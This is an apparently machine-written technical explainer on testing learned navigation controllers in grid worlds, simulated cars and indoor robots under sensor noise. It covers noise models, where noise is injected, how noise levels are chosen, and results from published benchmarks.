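# Testing Learned Navigation Controllers Under Sensor Noise in Grid Worlds and Simulated Cars

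## What is tested when sensor noise is added to a learned navigation controller?

A learned navigation controller is a program that steers a robot, a vehicle or a simulated character using a rule it learned in training rather than one written by a programmer. This rule is called a *policy*. Most such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. An *observation* is what the policy receives from the sensors at one moment, and the *state* is the actual situation at that moment.

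Training usually runs in a simulator, where every reading can be exact, but real cameras, range finders and speedometers have errors. A noise test corrupts the observations a trained policy receives, leaves the rest of the simulation unchanged, and measures how far performance drops.

### Grid worlds and simulated cars

A grid world is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The standard example is MiniGrid, a free software library. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each cell as either empty or holding an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done). Their effects are deterministic by default, so a step forward into a free cell always succeeds.

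In the Four Rooms task, gaps in the walls connect four rooms, and the agent and a green goal square start in random places. According to *Four Rooms*, a page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, the agent receives a patch of 7 × 7 tiles, not the whole map, and the direction it is facing. Three whole numbers describe each tile: the kind of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked, so the patch contains 147 numbers. An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and one that runs out of time earns nothing.

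In a simulated car task, the policy controls steering and speed. CarRacing, the simplest of the common ones, generates a new track for every run. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* specifies the observation as a top-down colour image of 96 × 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers. The policy outputs values for steering, gas and brake. The car loses 0.1 points per frame and earns 1000 for a complete lap, so finishing in 732 frames scores 926.8. If the car drives far off the track, it loses 100 points and the run ends. The Farama Foundation also limits each run to 1000 steps.

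Other driving simulators supply different observations. Highway-env, a simulator of motorway traffic, usually gives the policy a short table of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Researchers often use TORCS, a racing simulator, with readings of the distance to the edge of the track. CARLA simulates city streets and offers camera images and laser scans. A list of physical quantities like the Highway-env table is called a state vector, and it can be very short. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) pairs CarRacing with a maze in which the policy receives only the agent's position and velocity.

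### Scoring a run

One attempt at the task is an *episode*. It ends when the agent succeeds, fails for good or uses up its steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal within the limits. Neither shows directly how good the route was. For that, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL:

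$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 q_1 + S_2 q_2 + \dots + S_N q_N}{N}, \qquad q_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

N is the number of test episodes, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and p is the length of the route the agent took. The factor q is 1 when the agent takes the shortest route and shrinks as its route grows longer. The measure is still standard. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists it beside the success rate as a key metric.

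An agent has an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.5 if it takes the shortest route in half its episodes and fails in the rest, or if it always arrives but by a route twice as long as necessary. Noise can cause either problem, by getting an agent lost or by making it zigzag, so SPL should be reported alongside the success rate.

SPL also misses some damage altogether. As *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out, turning on the spot does not lower the score, so an agent whose flickering observations make it swivel left and right before every step can still score perfectly. The Four Rooms reward would fall in this case because it counts turns as steps. SPL is even less suitable for cars. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) objects that the shortest path is often not the fastest, and that SPL favours tight turns however much they slow a vehicle with momentum. More natural measures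 for driving are return, distance covered, and the number of crashes or departures from the road.

Success rates also depend on what counts as reaching the goal. Anderson and colleagues wanted the agent to issue an explicit "done" signal, so that an agent that stumbles upon the goal gets no credit. Four Rooms has a "done" action but does not use it, and the episode ends as soon as the agent enters the goal square. A policy that noise has reduced to random wandering will therefore still succeed sometimes, so a success rate of, say, 15% under heavy noise means little without a random policy's success rate on the same maps for comparison.

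Whatever the measure, the simulator should compute it from the true state. Only the policy receives the noise.

### Where the noise enters

Mathematically the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the agent has no direct access to the state. Each time step has three stages:

$$o_t \sim p(o\mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a\mid o_t, m_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s'\mid s_t, a_t)$$

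The state s produces an observation o. The policy π chooses an action a based on o and its *memory* m, which is whatever it has retained from earlier observations. Many policies have no memory. The state and action then produce the next state. In unmodified MiniGrid, each state has exactly one observation. When sensor noise is added, the same state can produce different observations.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole step, including the reward r, as one product:

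$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The full chain rule expansion also conditions the next state and the reward on the observation. Both terms can omit the observation because what the camera shows does not affect where the walls are. Sensor noise can therefore change only the p(o|s) term in the product.

Slippery wheels differ from sensor noise because they change p(s′|s,a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Under sensor noise, an agent facing a wall may see free floor in its patch and try to step forward, but the wall stops it as it would in the clean condition. With unreliable movement, the patch shows the wall correctly and the agent chooses to turn left, but a different action may be carried out. Miniworld, the three-dimensional counterpart of MiniGrid, has a ready-made tool that makes movement unreliable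 without adding sensor noise. By default, it carries out the chosen action with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise substitutes another, as Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* documents.

The two are easy to confuse in the results, because one wrong observation can send the agent somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, which changes every later state. Wibowo and colleagues treat such differences as consequences of the change, and look for its source in the factor the tester altered. These consequences still affect the score. In a closed-loop test like this one, where actions determine later observations, a policy may recover from a bad reading at the next step, or the errors may build up until the car is in the grass.

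Whether some disturbances count as observation faults depends on what the state includes. Fog in CARLA degrades a camera image much as noise does, but it is part of the simulated street. Wibowo and colleagues assign weather to the scene and only changes to the camera itself to the observation mechanism. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a software suite for testing policies under disturbance, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) classify delays, like sensor noise, as observation faults. But a delayed reading depends on an earlier state, so p(o|s) can describe it only if the state includes the recent past.

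### Five places where a test can differ from training

Wibowo and colleagues use the five factors as their taxonomy. Any difference between training and test must start in at least one of them, and the team built a 30 × 30 grid world in which they could alter each factor separately. The car examples in the last column illustrate the same five categories.

| Component | Factor | Change in the grid world | Similar change for a car |
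|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s₀) | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | New road layout |
| Observation mechanism | p(o\|s) | Field of view shifts by one cell along both axes | Noisy camera |
| Policy implementation | p(a\|s,o) | Coarser rounding of the scores that decide the action | Cheaper onboard chip |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′\|s,a) | Obstacles move one cell per step | Wet road |
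| Reward mechanism | p(r\|s,a,s′) | Different points for moves, collisions and the goal | Different penalty for leaving the road |

Agents using three standard learning algorithms trained for 250 episodes, then for 150 more after one change was introduced. When the field of view shifted, the average success rate of one algorithm, DQN, fell from 0.96 to 0.44, while that of another, PPO, went from 0.73 to 0.76. When the obstacles began to move instead, DQN fell to 0.80 and PPO to 0.46. These are averages over five runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. PPO was also still improving when the field of view shifted, so its steady average hides a temporary dip to 0.54. Because the agents kept learning, the experiment measures recovery as well as resistance, and the shift in the field of view was a fixed offset, not random noise. Even so, an evaluator who tested only one of the changes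 would have picked the wrong algorithm for the other.

Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness covers only the components and the particular changes that someone has tested. The particular change matters as much as the component. In the CARLA results that they reanalyse, an image-based method called SVEA had a return of roughly 90 in training and 98 under mild changes of weather and lighting, but only 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts, even though both kinds of change are to the initial state.

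They also mapped eleven published studies of robustness and adaptation onto the taxonomy, and none tested a shift in the observation mechanism. One changed the background colours in CarRacing, which altered the scene but left the camera accurate. The eleven studies are illustrations, not a systematic sample, and tests with noisy observations do exist, including one that they reanalyse. The mapping shows that a paper can report robustness, even to visual change, without having made a sensor less accurate.

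### Equal standard deviations, unequal disturbances

The reanalysed test comes from Gu and colleagues, and its subject is a running robot, not a navigator. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged simulated machine that earns reward for moving forward. Gu and colleagues trained policies for it with PPO in noise-free conditions, on three random seeds, and then tested them with Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind, added either to the observations or to the actions. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the returns:

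| Noise in the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5751 | – |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On actions | 0.10 | 3790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3072 | 47% |

The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and an episode lasts 1000 steps. A drop in return from 5751 to 901 therefore means that the robot's average speed fell from about six metres per second to about one.

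Noise of 0.10 means different things in different rows of the table, so the table does not show that policies are more than twice as sensitive to bad sensors as to bad motors. The actions are six torques, and Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives each a range from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.10 is one twentieth of the range. If a torque is already at its limit, noise can push it only one way. The observations are seventeen numbers with no fixed bounds and four different units. An error of 0.10 is large for some of them, such as the height of the body (ten centimetres) or the angle of a joint (nearly six degrees), but may be negligible for the speed at which a joint turns in a fast gait (a tenth of a radian per second). Sensor noise also disturbs more numbers than motor noise does, seventeen rather than six. Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong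 changes.

A further difference would remain even if all the units matched. Action noise goes straight to the motors, whereas observation noise has to pass through the policy first. For a policy without memory, and for small errors ε, the action becomes approximately

$$\pi(o+\varepsilon) \approx \pi(o) + J\varepsilon$$

where J is the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each action for a small change in each reading. If the errors in the readings are independent with variance σ², the resulting errors in the actions have covariance σ²JJᵀ, against σ² times the identity matrix for noise on the actions themselves. Where the policy reacts steeply, say with a change of 0.3 in torque for a change of 0.1 in a joint angle, it triples the noise before the motors receive it. Where it reacts weakly, it damps the noise.

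Adding sensor noise largely tests those slopes and whether the body or the car can absorb the errors they let through. A policy that ignored its observations would have J equal to zero and would lose no performance at any noise level, however badly it drove without noise.

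## Which kinds of sensor noise should a test include?

For every sensor the policy uses, a test should include at least one error that changes from step to step, one that persists through the episode, and one that removes readings. Which other errors to include depends on the hardware. Gaussian noise like that added to HalfCheetah is a common choice, but few sensors err only in that way. Laser scanners miss glass doors, gyroscopes drift as they warm up, and a camera with a loose cable delivers black frames. A policy that tolerates one of these faults may fail completely under another.

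### The main noise models

In this table, x is the true reading and o is the observation. The errors ε and η are random, with a mean of zero, and take new values at every step.

| Noise model | Formula | Typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | o = x + ε, with standard deviation σ | Electronic noise in the sensor |
| Proportional to distance | o = x(1 + ε) | Range finder whose error grows with range |
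| Constant offset | o = x + b, with b fixed for the episode | Poor calibration, crooked mounting |
| Slow drift | oₜ = xₜ + bₜ, with bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + ηₜ | Gyroscope changing temperature |
| Missing reading | o = x with probability 1 − p, otherwise a fill value | Glass, mirrors, weak reflections |
| Whole-frame loss | As for a missing reading, with one draw for the entire image | Loose cable, hardware failure |
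| Quantization | o = q × round(x/q) | Few bits per reading |
| Blur | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours | Fast movement, poor focus |
| Low light | o = cx + ε, with c between 0 and 1 | Too few photons |
| Wrong cell label | o = x with probability 1 − p, otherwise another label | Misidentified object |

Real sensors often combine several of these errors. The vehicle simulator MVSim gives each axis of a gyroscope or accelerometer independent Gaussian noise plus a drift that follows a random walk. After t steps, a random walk has a standard deviation √t times that of a single step, so the drift can grow without limit. The robot simulator Gazebo's *Noise.hh source* has a setting for the correlation time of the drift, the period over which successive errors stay similar. NIST's *depth camera image quality definition and measurement* points to temperature changes, shocks and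 vibration as sources of constant offsets in depth cameras, all of which can make recalibration necessary.

Simulated range sensors need noise that grows with distance. Martin Pecka, in *Noisy depth camera sensor for Gazebo*, calls additive noise of a fixed size "not very good for depth images" and noise proportional to distance "a bit better". For a stereo camera, even proportional noise grows too slowly. A stereo camera compares the images from two lenses and calculates distance as z = fB/d, where f is the focal length, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift of an object between the two images. A small error δ in the shift changes the calculated distance by about z²δ/(fB), so the error grows with the square of the distance. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (Tan and Lam, 2026) uses noise of this form. At its higher setting, σ = 0.05z², the typical error is 5 cm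 at one metre and 80 cm at four metres.

Laser scanners measure direction more accurately than distance. According to CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020), the driving simulator adds noise by moving each laser point only along its own ray. It can also delete points at random, and is more likely to delete those with weak reflections.

When a reading is missing, the policy still receives a number. A zero may make the policy react as if an obstacle were touching the sensor, while the maximum range may make it react as if the space were open. The test should use whatever value the real sensor delivers in that case.

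*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) simulates low light by darkening images unevenly, because indoor light comes from particular places, and then adding the noise that a camera chip produces in the dark. This noise includes shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons, and errors shared by a whole row of pixels. Uniform darkening alone is a much weaker test, because a policy can undo it by rescaling the image's brightness.

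Grid worlds need a separate noise model because their readings are labels, not quantities. MiniGrid encodes an empty cell as 1, a wall as 2 and a goal as 8. Gaussian noise rounded to whole numbers would often turn empty cells into walls and hardly ever into goals, because of how the programmers numbered the objects. A better model replaces each label with a different one with probability p. The tester can choose the replacement uniformly from the other labels or use a confusion matrix, which records how often an object detector mistakes each kind of object for another. Even a small p can affect most observations. With p = 0.02 and 49 tiles in view, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or 63%.

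"Gaussian noise" can also mean irrelevant random data added alongside exact readings. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, append up to 128 random numbers to the readings, or fill an image's background with random pixels while leaving the robot in front of it untouched. The random background was the hardest of their six image settings. But because the relevant readings stay exact, these tests measure whether a policy can learn to ignore distractions, not whether it can cope with a faulty sensor.

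### Where to add the noise

Software usually clips a sensor reading to a permitted range and rescales it before the policy receives it. It often also stacks the last few readings into one input so that a policy without memory can detect movement. *Source code for isaaclab.managers.observation_manager*, from Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, adds noise before all three steps. According to a comment in the code, noise added after clipping or scaling could be "artificially constrained or amplified".

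Scaling is the easiest place to make a large mistake. Suppose a range finder measures up to 10 metres and the software divides its readings by 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes typical errors of 10 cm if added before the division, but one metre if added after. The order also matters for clipping because it changes which readings are possible. A real scanner with a limit of 10 metres returns 10 for a wall at 15 metres, and a few centimetres of noise before clipping don't change that reading. Noise added after clipping can produce values such as 10.1, which the scanner cannot return and which did not occur in the policy's training.

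When a policy's input stacks the last four readings, each reading stays in the input for four steps. Noise added before stacking gives a reading the same error at all four steps, as it would have on a real robot. If the noise is added to the finished stack instead, the reading gets a new error at every step. A policy with memory could then average four noisy versions of a single measurement, which would make the test too easy.

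mjlab's *Observations*, the documentation of a similar framework, has the same order but inserts sensor delay between scaling and stacking. It also distinguishes noise that starts afresh at each step from noise that keeps its own record between steps, which offsets and drift require. One switch turns off all noise for a whole group of observations. A tester who overlooks it will run the clean condition twice and find a perfectly robust policy.

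A test can also add noise to a value calculated from the sensor reading instead of to the raw reading. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) applies proportional noise to the depth of a single pixel, the one the agent has selected as its next waypoint. If the resulting waypoint lies inside an obstacle, the software moves it to the nearest free point. At σ = 0.2, the success rate fell by 2.8 points from 66.2%. This shows that the agent tolerates misplaced waypoints, but it doesn't show that the agent tolerates a noisy depth camera, which would corrupt all the pixels.

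### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose an agent stands still and measures the distance x to a wall n times. Each reading contains a constant offset b and an independent error ε with standard deviation σ. The average of the readings is

$$\bar{o} = x + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t$$

The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

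$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{o}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{o}-x)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging n independent readings reduces the random error from σ to σ/√n but leaves a constant offset unchanged. With σ = 10 cm and an offset of 10 cm, averaging 25 readings reduces the random error to 2 cm, while the offset remains 10 cm.

Drift lies between these two cases. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, averaging 25 readings reduces a 10 cm error only to about 7 cm, the same reduction as averaging two independent readings.

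Only a policy with memory can average readings in this way, and a moving agent must also allow for how its own movement changes them. A stack of four frames can at best halve the error. Policies without memory still benefit a little from independent noise, because small steering errors to the left and right partly cancel along the car's path, while a constant offset pushes the car the same way at every step. Memory can help against an offset only if the policy can compare the reading with something else, such as a second sensor or a bump against a wall that should have been 10 cm away according to the scanner.

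Independent errors affect speed estimates more than a constant offset does, the reverse of their effect on position. If a policy estimates speed by subtracting one position from the next, a constant offset cancels, but the independent errors combine to √2σ. With σ = 10 cm and a tenth of a second between readings, the speed estimate is typically wrong by 1.4 metres per second. A test needs both kinds of error because a policy may depend on positions, speeds or both.

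*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares independent noise with constant offsets, though in manipulation rather than navigation. A robot hand fits together two parts it is holding, using a policy with recurrent memory, an internal record that it updates at each step. The policy trained with independent noise of 1 cm on the positions of the parts. In simulated tests of fitting a cap on a marker, it scored 963.7 when the noise rose to 3 cm, but 670.9 when a constant offset of 3 cm was added to the baseline noise. A policy that received only the hand's joint angles, without object positions, scored 338.0. When the task was to insert the plunger of a syringe, large offsets brought the first policy's score below that of the policy without object positions.

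These results fit the averaging argument, but training may explain part of the gap, because the policy was trained with independent noise and never with a constant position offset.

*Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) studied correlated noise in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, using policies that had no memory and were trained with the noise. Correlated noise created statistical links between observations two or more steps apart, and returns were lower when these links were stronger. Independent noise created few strong links, even when it was large enough to ruin the return. Earlier readings are still useful under independent noise, because averaging them reduces the error. Mysore's measure counts only linear links that pass a significance test.

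Missing data can be independent or persistent too. If a simulator drops each frame independently with a probability of 0.2, the chance that five given consecutive frames are all missing is 0.03%. A loose cable can interrupt the image for much longer. A policy that remembers the last good frame may pass a test with independent drops and still drive off the road during a long interruption.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

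A worst-case perturbation is the error that harms the policy most among all errors up to a given size, and it can be far more damaging than random noise of that size. Suppose an action depends on d sensor readings, and its gradient with respect to them is g, with length ‖g‖. Independent noise of σ in each reading typically changes the action by σ‖g‖. This noise has a typical length of σ√d, and an error of the same length in the direction of g changes the action by σ√d‖g‖. For small errors, the worst case is therefore √d times as strong, or 166 times for the 27,648 numbers in a CarRacing image. The random noise has less effect because errors in different pixels mostly cancel, much as independent errors at different times do. Random noise is the appropriate model for ordinary hardware faults, but passing a random-noise test is no evidence of safety against deliberate tampering.

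### Camera faults with and without a depth sensor

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) built *ROBUSTNAV*, an early benchmark for faults in indoor navigation. They trained agents without these faults in 60 simulated apartment scenes and tested them in 15 others, with about 1,100 episodes per task. In PointNav, the agent must reach given coordinates with GPS and a compass. In ObjectNav, it must find an object, such as a television, without GPS or a compass. Each agent came in two versions, one with only a colour camera and one that also had a depth camera.

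The benchmark has seven visual corruptions, which affect the colour image, and four dynamics corruptions, which affect movement. Speckle noise is random error proportional to each pixel's brightness, and spatter imitates dirt or water on the lens. The table gives success rates in per cent, measured at the strongest setting for corruptions with adjustable severity.

| Corruption | PointNav, colour | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
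|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 31 | 36 |
| Low light | 94 | 99 | 11 | 22 |
| Motion blur | 96 | 99 | 11 | 20 |
| Cracked lens | 82 | 96 | 7 | 24 |
| Poor focus | 76 | 99 | 5 | 19 |
| Speckle noise | 67 | 99 | 9 | 19 |
| Half the field of view | 42 | 89 | 10 | 10 |
| Spatter | 34 | 99 | 7 | 21 |

In PointNav, adding depth almost removes the effect of most camera faults. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that the agents with depth rely much less on the colour image. The depth readings were always clean, so the 99% under spatter shows that this agent can do the task without a good colour image, but not how it would do if the depth camera failed. In ObjectNav the agent has to recognise the object, and depth is a poor substitute for colour for that. Under most of the camera faults, the agent with depth loses between a third and a half of its successes.

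The order of severity for navigation would have been hard to guess from image recognition results. When the team applied the same corruptions to a standard image classifier, its accuracy fell from 70% to 20% under spatter and to 8% under speckle noise. But spatter harmed the PointNav agent with only a colour camera far more than speckle noise did.

Among the dynamics corruptions, the failure of one turning action reduced PointNav success to 21%, with or without depth. The others reduced it by six points or less, and they allow a rough comparison of persistent and independent errors. One kept the same error in step length and turning angle for the whole episode, and another drew a new error of about the same typical size at every step. PointNav agents with depth succeeded in 93% of episodes with the fixed error and 97% with the changing one, while colour-only agents succeeded in 93% and 95%.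 In ObjectNav, only the agents with depth did worse under the fixed error. Agents can observe and correct these movement errors, so an offset in a sensor could well reduce success more.

### Depth faults

Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the depth readings. Their benchmark covers seven existing agents. ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written directions, while WMNav, L3MVN, VLFM and PSL search for a named object. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only a colour camera, while the other four also use depth.

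The eight camera corruptions are motion blur, low light with and without noise, spatter, lens flare, poor focus, a black disc covering part of the view, and random black frames. The four depth corruptions are Gaussian noise, missing data, quantization, and multipath error, which occurs when light from a depth camera bounces off a corner or glossy surface and takes a longer path back. Five other corruptions test how the controller handles language rather than sensor noise, because they alter the written directions, for example by masking words or adding misleading text.

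Gaussian noise did the most damage to depth, but only in some agents. These are success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Clean | Gaussian depth noise | Multipath error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56 | 53 | 53 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | 47 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 34 |
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | 27 |

The order changed under other depth faults. Missing data reduced ETPNav from 56% to 37% and L3MVN from 50% to 25%. Quantization barely affected L3MVN and VLFM but reduced ETPNav from 65% to 48% on a second set of directions. A test with only Gaussian noise would have missed the two depth faults that hurt ETPNav most.

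How an agent uses its depth readings seems to matter more than whether it has them. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to distorted occupancy grids, which are maps of free and blocked space. WMNav makes most of its decisions from colour images and uses depth only to locate things. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth alone and lost only three points under Gaussian noise.

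In an experiment by Tan and Lam, the kind of sensor noise determined which of two systems was more robust. Their own system uses fixed geometry to calculate an obstacle map from depth, while NavDP is a larger network that learns the whole task from data. With noise of σ = 0.05z², their system kept only 19% of its clean success rate, while NavDP kept 92%. When 30% of the depth readings were missing, their system kept 91% and NavDP kept 61%. Each figure comes from about 100 episodes, but the gaps are too large to be chance.

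A filter that replaced each depth pixel with the median of a 3 × 3 block restored the system to its noise-free performance. This suggests that fixed geometric calculations turn scattered errors into false obstacles, whereas a learned network may smooth the errors out. The filter works because neighbouring pixels have different errors, so it would not correct an offset shared by the whole image.

Camera faults in NavTrust hurt the colour-only agents most. With random black frames, NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL lost between 22 and 27 points, while ETPNav lost 15 and L3MVN lost none. The seven agents differ in more than their sensors, so this is weaker evidence for the value of depth than the comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who trained the same kind of agent with and without depth. Spatter was the worst camera fault for their colour-only PointNav agent but among the mild ones in NavTrust.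 The two benchmarks use different agents and severities, so a corruption with the same name can have a different effect in each.

A ranking based on camera faults alone would have put VLFM first, since it kept an average of 94% of its clean success rate under the eight camera corruptions, more than any other agent. But it never reached its goal with Gaussian depth noise.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ETPNav and Uni-NaVid on a real robot in a laboratory. Both reached the goal in 25 steps under clean conditions. With noisy low-light images or black frames, Uni-NaVid failed, while ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps, respectively. This agrees with the simulated results for camera faults, although two agents in one room provide limited evidence.

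## How large should the noise be?

Almost any policy that uses its sensors will pass a noise test if the noise is weak enough and fail if it is strong enough, so the result depends on the noise level the tester chooses. Testers commonly match the noise to the real sensor's measured error, set it to two or three times that error, or raise it until the policy fails.

Testing at the sensor's measured noise level shows how the policy should cope with that sensor in the conditions of the measurement. Testing at a multiple of that level shows whether the policy could also cope with a somewhat worse sensor. Only raising the noise until the policy fails shows how much worse the sensor could get. Interpreting that result still requires the measurement, because a failure at 50 cm leaves a much smaller margin if the real sensor errs by 40 cm than if it errs by 1 cm.

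### Converting levels into physical units

For readings scaled to run from 0 to 1, multiplying the noise by the sensor's maximum range R turns it back into metres:

$$\sigma_{\text{metres}} = \sigma_{\text{scaled}} \times R$$

A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore means 1 metre for a sensor with a range of 10 metres, and 3 metres for one with a range of 30 metres. Two papers could both report robustness to "noise of 0.1" even though one tested errors three times as large.

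Noise that is a modest percentage of a sensor's range can still be a large distance. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), the manual of a competition that used TORCS, describes 19 sensors that measure the distance to the edge of the track, with a range of 200 metres. When the noise option is on, the noise in these sensors has a standard deviation of 10% of that range, or 20 metres, which is more than the width of a four-lane road. Five "focus" sensors with the same range have noise of 1%, or 2 metres.

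A percentage may refer to the sensor's reading instead of its range. If a wall is 2 metres away and the sensor has a range of 10 metres, 10% of the range is 1 metre, but 10% of the reading is 0.2 metres.

In a grid world, where the level is the error rate p per cell, the share of observations with at least one wrong cell among the 49 in view is

$$1-(1-p)^{49}$$

An error rate of 1% per cell corrupts about 39% of observations, and 5% corrupts about 92%. If the software instead corrupts each of the 147 numbers in the patch with a probability of 1%, it corrupts about 77% of observations. To corrupt only one observation in ten, a tester needs a rate of about 0.2% per cell.

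The share of corrupted observations makes the noise look worse than it is, because many of the wrong cells don't affect the next move. At a noise rate of 1% per cell, the cell directly in front of the agent is wrong in only one step in a hundred. A report should therefore give the rate per cell as well.

### Measuring the real sensor

To measure a range finder's error, the tester points it at a target at a known distance and records many readings. The standard deviation of the readings is the random error, and the difference between their mean and the true distance is the offset. With n independent readings, the estimated standard deviation has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 9% for 60 readings.

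Measurement conditions can matter more than the number of readings. For *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, Meeden (1998) recorded readings from light sensors, camera pixels and sonar once a second for a minute. The light readings varied more when the lamp was two feet away than when it was one foot away, so a noise level measured in bright light would be too low for a dim room. The sonar readings hardly varied, but the robot was standing still, and Meeden expected more noise from a moving one.

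Meeden also found that the readings of neighbouring light sensors were correlated. For one pair, the correlation was 5% with the near lamp and 85% with the far one. Averaging removes less noise when the errors are correlated. Averaging two readings with correlation ρ reduces the error from σ to σ√((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.72σ for a correlation of 5% but 0.96σ for 85%. A test that gives each sensor the right standard deviation but independent errors is therefore too easy for a policy that combines sensors.

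A tester without the hardware can use someone else's measurements. Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024) did this in *HM3D-OVON*, a benchmark in which agents search for named objects. They took their sensor noise from a published study of measurement uncertainty. At each step, they added errors of up to 7 mm and 2° to the odometry, the robot's running estimate of its position and heading. They also added movement errors that other researchers had recorded on a similar robot.

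On a map, an error of two degrees shifts an object 5 metres away by 17 cm, which is not negligible. VLFM, the map-building agent that failed under Gaussian depth noise in NavTrust, fell from 35.2% to 29.1% on kinds of object absent from the benchmark's training set. A second agent, which explores with a learned policy, fell from 37.1% to 36.9%. Yokoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned policy, which explores with a colour camera alone and does not depend on precise odometry. The camera images were clean, so the test does not show how camera noise would affect the policy.

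### No noise, observed noise and double noise

The best-known experiment on noise levels varied the noise in training and tested the controllers on a real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, used the Khepera, a round robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and can also measure light. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot and used it to produce controllers by artificial evolution, in which a program scores many candidate networks and breeds new ones from the better scorers.

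The team ran evolution on two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena with four cylinders. In light seeking, it had to reach a desk lamp at the other end of a larger arena. Each task had five runs with no noise, five with noise at the level observed on the robot, and five with double that standard deviation. The noise affected the sensors and the motors. Each of the thirty runs scored 1,000 candidates, each in two trials of 20 simulated seconds.

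The team then loaded the resulting controllers onto the real Khepera and gave each of them two marks out of ten. One was for how well the controller behaved in simulation, and the other for how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched the simulation. The averages were:

| Noise during evolution | Obstacle avoidance: match | Obstacle avoidance: behaviour | Light seeking: match | Light seeking: behaviour |
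|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Observed level | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Controllers from the simulator with the observed level of noise did best in every column. Those from the noise-free simulator mostly moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, while those from the double-noise simulator mostly moved less erratically or responded more weakly.

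A simulator with too little noise can produce a controller that fails on a real robot. One obstacle avoider from the noise-free simulator always turned through exactly ninety degrees. In simulation, these turns took it round and round the arena without a collision, which earned a good score. The real robot never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so it could not settle into this circuit. The network also ignored obstacles on one side, which had not mattered on the simulated circuit, and the real robot ran into them.

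The opposite case was a light seeker from the double-noise simulator. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received barely enough light to register, and the network rounded both inputs down to their lowest band. To move forward, the robot needed both inputs to rise above that band at the same moment. The extra noise in the simulator regularly caused this, but it happened too rarely on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its match score was 2, the lowest of all thirty.

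A made-up example shows how strongly the noise level affects how often two inputs cross into the next band together. Suppose each input lies two observed standard deviations below that band. With Gaussian noise, the probability per update is 2.3% that a given input crosses and 0.05% that both do. The network updated ten times a second, so both would cross together about once every three minutes. Doubling the noise reduces the gap to one standard deviation. The probabilities then rise to 16% and 2.5%, and both inputs would cross together about every four seconds.

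### Small samples and subjective marks

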